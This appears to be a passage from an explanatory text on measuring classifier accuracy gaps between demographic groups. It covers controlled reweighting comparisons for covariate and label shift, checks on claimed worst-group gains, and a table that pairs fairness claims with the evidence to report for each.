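Even a sound and precise evaluation can find an accuracy gap that a better classifier would not close. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of either 5% or 95%, while everyone in another has a risk of either 45% or 55%. A classifier given each person's exact risk is right 95% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. Pfohl and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the groups have a different mix of features, but people with the same features have the same risk in both groups.

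They propose a controlled comparison to identify such cases. The evaluator weights the whole population so that its features match those of one group, then compares the classifier's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group. In the example, the two would be equal, so the difference in features explains the gap. The right variable to match depends on how the data arose:

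- **Covariate shift:** match on the features.
- **Label shift,** where only the frequency of the label differs: match on the true label, provided the classifier doesn't use the group.
- **Other differences between groups:** match on predicted risk, which explains the gap only if the predictions are the best possible for each group.

A result of zero is not enough to show that a classifier is fair. Under covariate shift, a very poor classifier that ignores the group would also get zero, because it performs equally badly on people with the same features. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary results by group, and stating the assumptions about how the data arose. On US census data, differences in features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health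 insurance.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists accuracy, calibration, precision and worst-case performance among the useful measures for subgroups, and warns that nobody can test every combination of attributes. Marchenko and Somov propose seven checks for a claimed improvement in the worst group, six of which need only existing predictions. Those six include comparing the gain with what chance would produce, reporting how often the worst group stays the worst under resampling, and tracking the group that was worst at the start. The seventh is to repeat the test on another model. Four improvements had passed their earlier checks, but none held on either of two other models.

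Together with the problems of selection and sampling, this guidance suggests the following pairings of claim and evidence:

| Claim | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier works well for the people it will serve | Standard accuracy, with true and false positive rates by group | How closely the data match the place of use; controlled comparisons for any gaps |
| It can do the task when group and label are unrelated | Cell-balanced accuracy | Original cell counts, weights and all cell accuracies; how the developer selected the model |
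| It does not fail badly for any combination of group and label | Worst-cell accuracy | Number of cells, size of the worst one, and how often it stays the worst under resampling |
| It does not reproduce bias in past decisions | Accuracy against corrected labels | Who corrected the labels, how, and what bias may remain |
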